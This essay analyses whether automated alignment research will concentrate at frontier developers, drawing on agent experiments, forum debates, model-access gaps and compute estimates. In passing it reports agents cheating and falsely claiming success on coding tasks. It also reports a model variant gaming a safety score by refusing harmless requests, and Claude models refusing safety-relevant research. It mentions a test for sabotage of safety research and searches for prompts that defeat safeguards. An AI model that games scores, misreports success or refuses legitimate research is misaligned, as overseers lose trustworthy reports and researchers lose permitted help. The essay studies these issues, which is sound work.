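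Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. Most sciences correct them over time, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous model. Nobody has measured how much worse agents would be, which is the weak point in the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite the high rates at which current models cheat and falsely claim success on impossible coding tasks, but people can catch those errors. They suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many the reviewers find, which would be a more direct test.

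The objection doesn't apply to Anthropic's claims that a method raises a particular score. A fixed program did the scoring, the August agents couldn't see the test questions, and both studies tried the methods on new tasks. These checks would probably have exposed a false claim about a score.

Someone still has to decide what the scores in these experiments mean. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on two small models may be weak evidence that people could supervise a superhuman one. Achieving most of the possible improvement on a deception benchmark doesn't show that a model will be honest in use.

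In one of the week-long searches, the highest score was misleading. The top version of the 32-billion-parameter model got 48 on the combined safety score, partly by refusing harmless requests, while the best version that passed every check got 22. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and built in a check that rejected it. The objection applies to shortcuts that nobody expects, and the April experiment produced several of those.

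Some direct evidence also suggests that models are poor judges of safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark from TasteVal, tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Other researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The benchmark includes only pairs on which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference, so it leaves out the hardest decisions.

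*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) fits this pattern. It examined agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The August finding that human ideas didn't help came from agents working towards benchmarks that people had already chosen. The findings may differ because agents need much less help reaching a target than setting one.

### Automated research outside the developers

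Outside groups have automated alignment research too, but most published examples cover only one part of the process. Several are in interpretability. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system, built partly at Harvard, in which agents propose competing explanations of what a part of a model does and write prompts to test them. On Google's open Gemma-2 models, the system produced better explanations than asking a model once. The nonprofit Foresight Institute sponsored *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which studies agents that explain how groups of a model's components work together.

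These projects are more like some of the developers' smaller ones than like Anthropic's two experiments. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for instance, used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and for prompts that could defeat a model's safeguards. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models repeatedly modify the best programs found so far.

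The UK AI Security Institute tested whether frontier models would try to sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It confirmed no attempts, but two Claude models often refused to help with research relevant to safety. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Such refusals could hinder researchers outside the developers, who can't retrain the models.

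TasteVal, by P-Zero Research, is the outside project closest to Anthropic's in computing power. It tested 20 models in about 950 runs of up to 40 GPU hours each, or as much as 38,000 GPU hours in total. Anthropic's two week-long searches used about 32,000. But TasteVal measures how well agents do AI research in general, and wasn't an attempt to make a model safer. No outside project described here matches the August study's search through 1,601 alignment methods.

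Outsiders could now attempt one, because Anthropic has released the software that ran the August agents. At $4 an hour per agent, running a team of five for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in inference, plus GPU rental.

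## Whether automation will concentrate alignment research or spread it

Cheap agents let outsiders do more alignment research, but outsiders' share of the field could still fall if developers run far more agents, or better ones. Some people expect the work to concentrate, because developers own the computing power and use their strongest models before anyone else can. Others expect it to spread, because anyone can rent a capable model for a few dollars an hour and Anthropic has released the software that ran its research agents. For most of 2026, outsiders have had models at most a few months behind the best, which favours the second forecast for now. That lag could matter much more if progress accelerates.

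### An exchange on LessWrong

Commenters on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) debated the two forecasts in April 2025. Nesov argued that people should still start theoretical work that would take them decades to finish, because AI systems might soon be able to continue it from a half-finished plan.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that the agents would also have to be told to work on it. If a developer's leaders don't respect a line of research, their agents are unlikely to pursue it, so outsiders should focus on making their ideas credible to those leaders.

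John Wentworth thought this was "entirely the wrong picture". He argued that no developer has a lasting advantage over the others, and that models close to the best soon reach the public. Researchers can therefore prompt such a model to work on their own agenda, whatever the developer's leaders think of it. He thought these researchers would do better to learn how to use AI researchers well.

Lucas Teixeira objected that developers do have a lasting advantage in computing power. He predicted that once agents can do research, developers will move much more of their compute to it, and automated research elsewhere won't be able to compete. Wentworth answered that developers don't act as a single group. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta all had plenty of compute, and only one needed to sell access to its models.

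That is a good reason to expect outsiders to keep some access, but it doesn't show that they can keep up. Teixeira then made this point, arguing that developers might keep selling access while using more compute for their own research than they sold, and that alignment work has to keep pace with capabilities. Wentworth replied that training models and using them are different skills, so companies would gain by selling to specialists. Wentworth also doubted that compute limits alignment research.

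Thane Ruthenis then suggested reasons every developer might stop selling its best model at about the same time. A model that is very good at cyberwarfare could bring a company more lawsuits and political pressure than it was worth. A model that can run a business might earn a company more if it kept the model and used it to start its own businesses, though another commenter, Petropolitan, doubted that technology executives would be good at this. Ruthenis thought developers might instead sell only to large, vetted customers. Even a short delay could create a large difference in ability, Ruthenis added, because models 90 days apart could differ as much as GPT-2 and GPT-4 if progress speeds up enough.

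Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) raises a concern about relative speed similar to Teixeira's. It describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. In the other, AI speeds up safety work, such as alignment research and risk evaluation. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or slow it down.

Developers run the capability loop, in which AI helps improve AI, on their newest models. Outsiders with older models would therefore be trying to make AI safe with weaker tools than developers use to improve it. Carlsmith does not forecast in his account who will do the alignment research.

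### The proposal for an outside organisation

Later that month, Marius Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) set out what outsiders could build. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, distinguished two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, agents carry out a procedure that people designed, such as writing test scenarios or attacking a model in known ways. In research automation, agents also come up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thought that agents could already do much of the pipeline work but doubted that they were ready for research automation.

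Hobbhahn suggested creating small organisations that each automate a single safety idea. An example budget of $2.5 million consists of $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If the results improved predictably with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. If not, it would close the organisation or try again. Compute makes up 60% of this budget, so even a small outside group would depend more on its funding than on the number of researchers it could hire.

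With support from Bogdan Ionut Cirstea and Ronak Mehta, one commenter was already raising money for a broader organisation that would automate research for safety groups and independent researchers. Another commenter asked whether this wouldn't work better at a major developer. The founder replied that Anthropic had a team on the problem, but that developers were unlikely to spend much time automating other people's research agendas.

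The questioner still thought that the work needed frontier models and a lot of compute, so people who wanted to do it might be better off joining a developer's safety team first. The founder said that governments, grantmakers and cloud companies could supply several million dollars' worth of compute, but that the infrastructure was lacking and could take more than two years to set up. The founder also thought that with good enough software around them, current models might do as well as the next generation, and outsiders might end up with better automated researchers than the developers.

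The last claim is hard to believe, because a developer can copy good software or build its own, then run it with a better model. The point about infrastructure was stronger, but the software that Anthropic released in August 2026 should save outsiders much of that work. They would still have to pay for large searches.

### How far ahead internal models are

Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) uses the term "model access gap" for the difference between what developers' staff can use and what outside safety researchers can use. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and thinks closing this gap could be worth more than increasing the staff of outside organisations tenfold.

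Nardo lists five reasons outside researchers may have worse access to AI models than a developer's own staff, starting with the one likely to matter most. A developer may never release its best model, or may release it late. It may add safeguards that block legitimate research. It may charge more than outsiders can afford or limit how much they use. It also might not let them train the model for their own tasks.

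The cost of a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research:

| Forecast date | Speed-up from the best internal model | From a model three months older | From a model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 | 3.3 |
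| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 | 9 |

A three-month delay puts outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4 in the first row and 20 in the last. Nardo expects these figures to overstate the gap, because outsiders will do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up less than it does software.

The gap widens only because the forecast assumes that growth keeps accelerating. If AI improved at a steady exponential rate, a three-month delay would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor. The trend in TasteVal looks steady so far, with the leading models' efficiency doubling about every three months. At that rate, a three-month delay would put outsiders behind by a factor of about two, and a six-month delay by a factor of about four.

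The clearest case of a developer withholding a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to secure their software. Ruthenis had predicted this kind of restriction a year earlier. According to Nardo, Anthropic chose organisations that run critical infrastructure, not those with the best security, so a safety group couldn't have qualified by protecting its computers better. In late June, hardly any of the outside safety groups on Nardo's list had access to the strongest models, as far as Nardo knew.

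Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Outsiders therefore waited two to three months after Mythos's restricted release for lasting access to a comparable model, and Anthropic's staff had presumably been using Mythos before April. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

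This weakens Wentworth's argument that one seller is enough, because a government can restrict every American developer at once. But the restriction was short. Nardo gave a probability of about 10% that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and outsiders have had newer models since. Nardo's more serious forecast is that developers probably won't sell AI systems that do research better than any human until they have built superintelligence, and that forecast is still unresolved.

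One commenter asked how companies could keep growing their revenue without releasing better models. Nardo suggested that sales of existing models could keep rising as more businesses adopted them, or that governments might provide money. Both are possible, but a company that withholds its best model while a competitor sells one nearly as good will lose customers.

Access to the best models can also differ between developers, and even among employees of the same company. A reply to Nardo argued that most safety work, weighted by quality, will happen outside the leading company when it matters most. A safety researcher at a developer will probably not work at the leading one, and the leader may restrict its best model to a small group of employees. If so, inside researchers as a whole would have less of an advantage than the gap between developers and outsiders suggests.

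### Safeguards on public models

Nardo didn't expect safeguards to matter much and hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about them, but several then did in the replies. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for their group's work on control, and that Fable refused a wider range of requests. Another said Fable was unusable for anything involving pre-training, even on toy models. A third had put about two million tokens of interpretability work on small models through Fable in one day without a refusal, and thought the other person's trouble came from switching models mid-conversation.

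These anecdotes come from Fable's first days back on sale, and some of the refusals look like errors that Anthropic could fix. If the refusals persist, they will hold back outsiders more than a delay of a few weeks would, unless the developers' own staff face them too. Nardo thought staff might, since companies also worry about untrustworthy employees.

Developers can make exceptions. One commenter noted that OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to test before release. Another said that Apollo Research had no such access to Fable. Nardo pointed out that permission to test a model isn't the same as permission to use it for one's own research. An organisation with privileged access for testing could still do the rest of its work with the public version.

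### Models that outsiders can download

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

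The gap is larger on some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, using a version of the same index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Companies can train their models to do well on a public test, so the private figure may be a better guide to unfamiliar work such as research.

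All these studies compare downloadable models with models sold to the public. If internal models are another three to six months ahead, as Nardo expects, Kimi K3.1 Pro is six to nine months behind the best internal model. Based on the TasteVal trend, it would use experimental compute between a quarter and an eighth as efficiently as that model.

Some evidence suggests that downloadable models are catching up with closed ones on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that downloadable models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. That length doubles every 3.9 months for downloadable models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, downloadable models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open software, and its report notes that the gap reopens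 with each round of releases.

### How much compute outsiders can buy

The forecasts also differ on whether outsiders could afford to run agents on the same scale as developers. In July 2025 Anthropic was offering outside safety researchers $1,000, and sometimes more, in free use of its models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). In Anthropic's August 2026 study, $1,000 would pay for about one team's work on one fault, excluding GPU costs.

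Free credits are enough to try the method but not to compete with a developer. Nardo expects prices to rise, because stronger models use more compute and developers have more profitable uses for their GPUs. Nardo is still optimistic that philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on AI labour, and suggests they invest in compute now to hedge against higher prices.

Neither Teixeira nor Wentworth gave a figure for how developers divide their compute, and both could turn out to be right. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites an estimate that global AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year. If a developer whose compute grows at that rate sells half of it now and a fifth a year later, it would sell about a third more compute than before, so outsiders could do more research. But it would keep about five times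 as much as before for itself.

The inside share of alignment research would rise only if the developer spent enough of that compute on alignment. Lermen suggests that the developer might not, because capability research has clear scores for agents to work towards, such as results on coding and mathematics tests, while qualities such as honesty are hard to define and measure. Developers may therefore get quicker returns from putting their agents to work on capabilities. An outside organisation devoted to safety could spend its whole budget on alignment.

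### Whether alignment work needs the newest model

Researchers can use a model to do research, or they can study the model itself. Anthropic's August experiment needed little privileged access for either purpose, so an outside group with enough money could have done most of it.

For the worker, a model that is a few months old may be good enough. Mozilla found that either kind of model could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and many alignment experiments are shorter than that. TasteVal also suggests that a delay raises costs more than it limits what agents can achieve. The quality of final results has improved more slowly, and at that rate a model three months behind would do about 13% worse. The gap could be larger on problems without clear scores.

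The model being studied is harder to replace. A failure that first appears in a new model can't be investigated in an old one, and an outsider can't check whether an unreleased model is safe without access to it. A reply to Nardo argued that access to models for study was about as important as access to models for doing research. Access for study would include permission to train the model further and to see its internal activity, neither of which comes with ordinary paid access.

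The same reply was fairly hopeful that outsiders would get access. Companies will want to depend less on trusting their employees, so they will need systems that let people train a model without being able to steal or misuse it. Giving a small number of outsiders the same access should then add little risk. These systems would reduce the technical obstacles, but a company could still refuse access to a group that might publish something embarrassing.

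### Whether people or agents are the limit

More agents will produce more alignment research only if someone can tell which of their results are good. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them. The easiest to judge is research that aims to increase a number. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments can test its predictions. Conceptual research has no such test, at least for now, so people have to judge its arguments by thinking them through.

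Anthropic's two experiments involved research with clear scores, where a group that can run ten times as many attempts has an obvious advantage. Extra compute helps much less with conceptual research. Carlsmith expects empirical work to be easier to automate and hopes that automated empirical work will then help automate the rest. If his expectation is correct, research with clear scores is likely to concentrate at developers first, while conceptual work will stay spread out for longer.

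Human attention could also become the limit on empirical work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), while 1,000 full-time readers could get through about 100 million words. This comparison overstates the problem because most of the text would be code and intermediate reasoning that nobody needs to read. Lermen also cites Anthropic's April experiment as an example of thousands of agents working in parallel, but its main run used nine.

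The August study is a more realistic example of the reading burden. Its agents wrote 1,601 short papers, which would take one person 20 working weeks to read at half an hour each. Automatic scoring made reading them unnecessary, but no existing program can score a conceptual argument.

If the supply of human researchers continues to limit alignment research, outsiders start with an advantage, because most alignment researchers seem to work outside frontier developers, though they might not stay there. Jurkovic expected a period when agents can run experiments well but can't manage research, and developers are eager to hire experts to supervise the agents. LessWrong's *Third-party model access* (2026) raises the possibility that outsiders who can't get good models should join a developer or switch to work that AI speeds up less. If many joined, developers' share of alignment research would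 rise even though human judgement was still scarce.

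## How the inside share changes as output depends more on compute

Whether automation concentrates alignment research inside frontier developers depends largely on how much results come to rely on compute instead of people. Frontier developers seem to have fewer alignment researchers than everyone else combined, but they probably spend more on compute. The projection below uses a short formula to illustrate how much that could change their share. It is not a forecast, and its first set of inputs is invented.

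### A formula for the inside share

Suppose that each side's output of alignment research is:

output = H^(1−b) × (mC)^b

H is the number of human researchers. C is the compute used for alignment research, both for experiments and for running AI agents. Model quality, m, multiplies C because a better model gets more out of each hour of compute. The exponent b runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly output depends on compute. Doubling the compute raises output by 15% if b is 0.2 and by 74% if b is 0.8.

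Dividing inside output by outside output gives a ratio, R, and the inside share follows from it:

R = (H_in / H_out)^(1−b) × (m_in C_in / m_out C_out)^b

inside share = R / (1 + R)

The inside share depends only on the ratios between the two sides, not on the size of the field. Suppose developers have half as many researchers as outsiders have, 20 times the compute, and models 1.5 times as good. Their combined advantage in compute and models is 20 × 1.5, or 30. At b = 0.2, R is 0.5^0.8 × 30^0.2, which is 0.574 × 1.974, or 1.13. The inside share is then 1.13 / 2.13, or 53%.

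| b | Inside share with 20 times the compute and better models | Inside share with twice the compute and equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 60% |

At b = 0, compute contributes nothing, and developers produce a third of the research because they have a third of the researchers. They pass half at b = 0.17. At 0.2, output still depends mostly on people, but the developers have so much more compute that they produce slightly more than half. At 0.5, people and compute count equally, so the developers' 30-fold advantage in compute outweighs their twofold disadvantage in researchers. At 0.8, headcount hardly matters. If outsiders doubled their number of researchers, the inside share would fall only from 93% to 92%.

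Research becomes highly concentrated only if it depends heavily on compute (a high b) and one side has far more compute. In the last column, where both sides have equal models and developers have only twice the compute, developers produce half the research at b = 0.5 and 60% at b = 0.8.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no diminishing returns to scale, so an organisation that doubles its researchers and its compute doubles its output. In practice, the best ideas probably get tried first, so output would grow more slowly than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for this by raising total research effort to a power. If that power were 0.5 for each side, R would shrink to its square root, and the 93% in the example would fall to 78%. The paper's equation also makes progress harder as knowledge builds up, but that should slow both sides equally as long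 as they work from the same published results.

Duplicated work, such as the August agents' drift towards the same approach, would also reduce the developers' advantage. If half of the developers' output repeated their own or one another's work, their share at b = 0.8 would be 87%. Outsiders duplicate work too, so the developers' share would fall only if they duplicated a larger fraction of their output than outsiders did.

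Anyone can use published results, but the formula counts them only toward the share of whoever produced them. Outsiders who wrote 7% of the research could still read and build on the rest if developers released it, but they would have much more trouble checking it all.

A bigger gap in this estimate is conceptual work, which extra agents speed up much less than tasks with clear scores. Suppose half of the value of alignment research comes from conceptual work, with b at 0, and half from tasks with clear scores, with b at 0.8. The inside share would be 33% for conceptual work and 93% for the scored tasks, which averages to 63%.

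That calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate, but progress may need both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks only people can do limit total output. In an extreme version, a fifth of the work needs people and nothing can replace it. Even infinitely fast agents could then raise output only fivefold, once the researchers had moved all their time to that fifth.

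The same reasoning came up when Thomas Kwa of METR wrote a post about what a large rise in Anthropic's code output meant for its research. A reader calculated that even very fast coding couldn't more than double the amount of code if other tasks had taken up half of the staff's time and were a strict bottleneck. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the post's assumptions.

### Compute inside frontier developers

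The best-known figure for safety compute is OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give its new superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and its leadership routinely rejected the team's requests for extra GPUs between reviews. The team published a paper on weak models supervising stronger ones, the problem that Anthropic's agents worked on in 2026, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

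One of the sources also told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first and most of it in the last year. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI what percentage it was dedicating to safety research if it wasn't dedicating the 20% it had pledged. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would keep its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research" over multiple years. That promise is much easier to keep, because safety-related research covers far more than one team's work on superhuman AI.

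The original wording also set the pledge at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If its compute has since grown 3.3-fold a year, the estimated global rate mentioned earlier, OpenAI could meet the pledge in full by devoting only about 0.6% of its mid-2026 compute to safety.

Another 20% figure from OpenAI is easy to confuse with the pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the extra compute used by new monitoring. That compute is used to watch models for signs of trouble and doesn't count as research.

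Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%. The 6% covers only one week at one company, relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety, and is a share of its research compute, not its total compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down.

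The developers don't seem to publish what they spend on research compute, so converting these percentages into money requires a guess. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together spend $10 billion to $50 billion a year on it, and 1% to 6% of that goes to safety, then they spend between $100 million and $3 billion a year on compute for safety research.

### Compute outside

Nvidia seems to have made the largest outside commitment of 2026 with a published value. It pledged computing capacity worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, to British safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). No government appears to have published a compute budget for alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year has to cover staff as well as compute.

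University researchers' compute use can be estimated from their papers. The typical project surveyed by Hao and colleagues took 123 days. Running four GPUs, the median number, day and night for that long would cost about $30,000 at $2.50 per GPU per hour. At $30,000 per paper, the roughly 900 safety papers that outsiders had at two leading conferences in 2026 would have required $27 million of compute.

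The average was 46 GPUs, far above the median, because a few papers used very large numbers of them. Using the average instead of the median gives about $310 million, though the largest projects in the sample may well belong to companies. Adding Nvidia's $50 million puts outside compute between roughly $75 million and $350 million a year. This estimate leaves out unpublished work and nonprofits that publish elsewhere, but it also assumes that no GPU is ever idle.

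The developers' safety compute could therefore be from about 0.3 to 40 times the outside total. The invented figure of 20 is possible but fairly high. A middle case might be $750 million inside and $150 million outside, a ratio of five.

Outside researchers lack money more than they lack chips to rent. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Epoch expected the leading developers' compute to keep growing faster than the world's in 2026, so outsiders may find less available in future.

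### How far compute can replace researchers

With a formula of this kind, an organisation that spends its budget efficiently will spend a fraction b of it on compute, so spending data can give a rough value for b. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, labour costs make up about 70% of research and development spending in general. If the rest all went on compute, b would be about 0.3.

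The estimate for a typical foundation-model project is lower. Hao and colleagues found a median of four people working on each one. If they worked full time for 123 days and each cost $100,000 a year, their labour cost about $135,000, against $30,000 for GPUs, making compute 18% of the total. The share would be higher if people worked part time and lower if the GPUs were often idle, so 0.2 is a reasonable figure for research of this size done mostly by people.

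Research at a developer depends more on compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. That gives b = 0.45, but only if people do all the labour, because Greenblatt's labour term includes work by AI. Agents also run on compute. If they do a fraction a of the labour, the exponent on all compute becomes:

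b = 0.45 + 0.55a

When agents do half the labour, b is 0.73. Automation therefore raises b even if experiments need no more compute than before. This version assumes that people and agents combine the same way as labour and compute, which is a large simplification.

Observed speed-ups don't establish the value of b. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Tadepalli says the assessment attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but argues that the true share is below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute as well.

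Under Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the rate of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. An outsider who sees only the faster progress therefore can't tell how much of it came from AI labour and how much from extra compute for experiments.

A formula with fixed exponents also assumes that compute and researchers can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula. A high σ means that compute can easily replace researchers, and a σ of 0 means that each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and any extra is useless. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for frontier AI research. Compute and researchers were strong substitutes in its main model, but σ was close to 0 when it accounted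 for the growing size of frontier experiments.

The two answers imply very different inside shares. If σ is 0 and everyone has enough compute, the developers in the first example produce 33% of the research, however many more GPUs they buy. If outsiders instead have enough compute for only a quarter of their researchers, the developers' share rises to 67%. If compute can fully replace people, the developers' share could approach 97%, which is their share of quality-adjusted compute.

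Many alignment experiments run on small models, so the estimate that allows for frontier-scale experiments may understate how easily labor can substitute for compute in this field. But both estimates describe AI research in general, and the paper warns that its data on compute and wages are limited.

Treating all compute as one input may also be misleading. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that runs agents from the compute for their experiments, and either can become the bottleneck. It also argues that extra compute for agents loses value if the number of human researchers doesn't keep up. A group that can afford thousands of agent-hours but few GPUs for experiments may have a long list of untested ideas.

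### The projection with better inputs

Estimates of the share of researchers who work inside frontier developers range from 7% to 41%, and 27% is one of the fairer comparisons. The TasteVal trend implies that developers' model advantage is a factor of two to four, which would fall to one if they gave outsiders the same models. With every input at its middle value, developers produce 62% of alignment research. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

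| Input | Range | Middle value | Inside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside compute as a multiple of outside | 0.3 to 40 | 5 | 32% to 81% |
| Dependence on compute, b | 0.2 to 0.73 | 0.45 | 42% to 80% |
| Inside share of researchers | 7% to 41% | 27% | 41% to 70% |
| Model advantage | 1 to 4 | 2 | 54% to 69% |

The compute ratio changes the inside share most, by 49 percentage points, and also has the weakest evidence of any input. The effect of b depends on this ratio. If developers spend 0.3 times as much on alignment compute as outsiders do, raising b from 0.2 to 0.73 increases the inside share only from 29% to 35%.

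The result ranges from 9% with every input at its lowest value to 97% with every input at its highest. The 62% is therefore not an estimate of the present share, and a slightly different guess about developers' spending could put it below half. The calculation still suggests that paper counts and headcounts could become misleading, even if accurate, because neither includes compute.

The compute ratio could also change quickly, since a developer can reassign GPUs much faster than anyone can train researchers. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety before their models reach a set level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. ptd bases the 25% on a loose analogy with the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. In the middle case, only quadrupling developers' safety compute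 would raise the inside share from 62% to 75%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take extra compute for safety research from a developer's customers or from its capability research. Taking it from customers early on cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one version of the model and from 25% to 14% in another. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works. Such a rule would probably raise the inside share as a side effect, unless it required developers to give some of the compute to outsiders.

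Outside funders could lower the inside share. In the middle case, Nvidia's $50 million a year lowers it from 66% to 62%. Outsiders would need about $450 million of compute a year, three times the middle estimate, to produce half of the research.

### Measuring research when papers are cheap

A paper count is useful only while papers take effort to write. Agents in Anthropic's August experiment wrote 1,601 short papers, more than the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. Each of the agents' papers cost about $6 in inference and $1 in GPU time. If about a tenth of the conference papers had an author at a developer, counting the agents' papers would raise the developers' share from 10% to 65%. An outside group could then lower it to 40% by spending about $12,000 on 1,601 papers of its own.

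Conferences would reject most of these papers, but counting only accepted papers would still only partly correct the count. Reviewers make mistakes, so a group that submits thousands of papers will get more of them accepted than a group that submits ten. Citation counts are just as unreliable if agents choose the references.

Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed method for tracking it. Each company would log every workload and convert its GPU-hours to a common unit, so that an hour on an old chip counts for less than an hour on a new one. It would then sort the workloads into categories such as serving customers, capability research and other research. The company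 would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check them.

Measuring compute in a common unit matters for comparisons with universities. Hao and colleagues found that an institution's total computing power correlated more clearly with its output of papers than its number of GPUs did, especially in industry.

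The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, and it would need changes to measure alignment research. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so most work on human feedback would be left out of the safety total. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which is accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research. But if that means 6% of a company's compute, the error could be as large as all the compute the company uses for safety. Outside groups would also have to report their compute.

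The public may not see the evidence behind an audit. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company to verify measurements like its compute shares. A single audited percentage for alignment should be easier to publish than the details of experiments, because it would reveal less to competitors.

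Compute is only an input, and a company could waste it. To measure output, experts could grade a random sample of each organisation's results every year without knowing who produced them. Another way would be to count the methods that a separate organisation has reproduced on a different model, and the methods that developers then use in models they release. Agents could do much of the reproduction cheaply when a result has a clear score. For results without one, funders could track how many hours people spend checking research that agents produced, and who employs those people.
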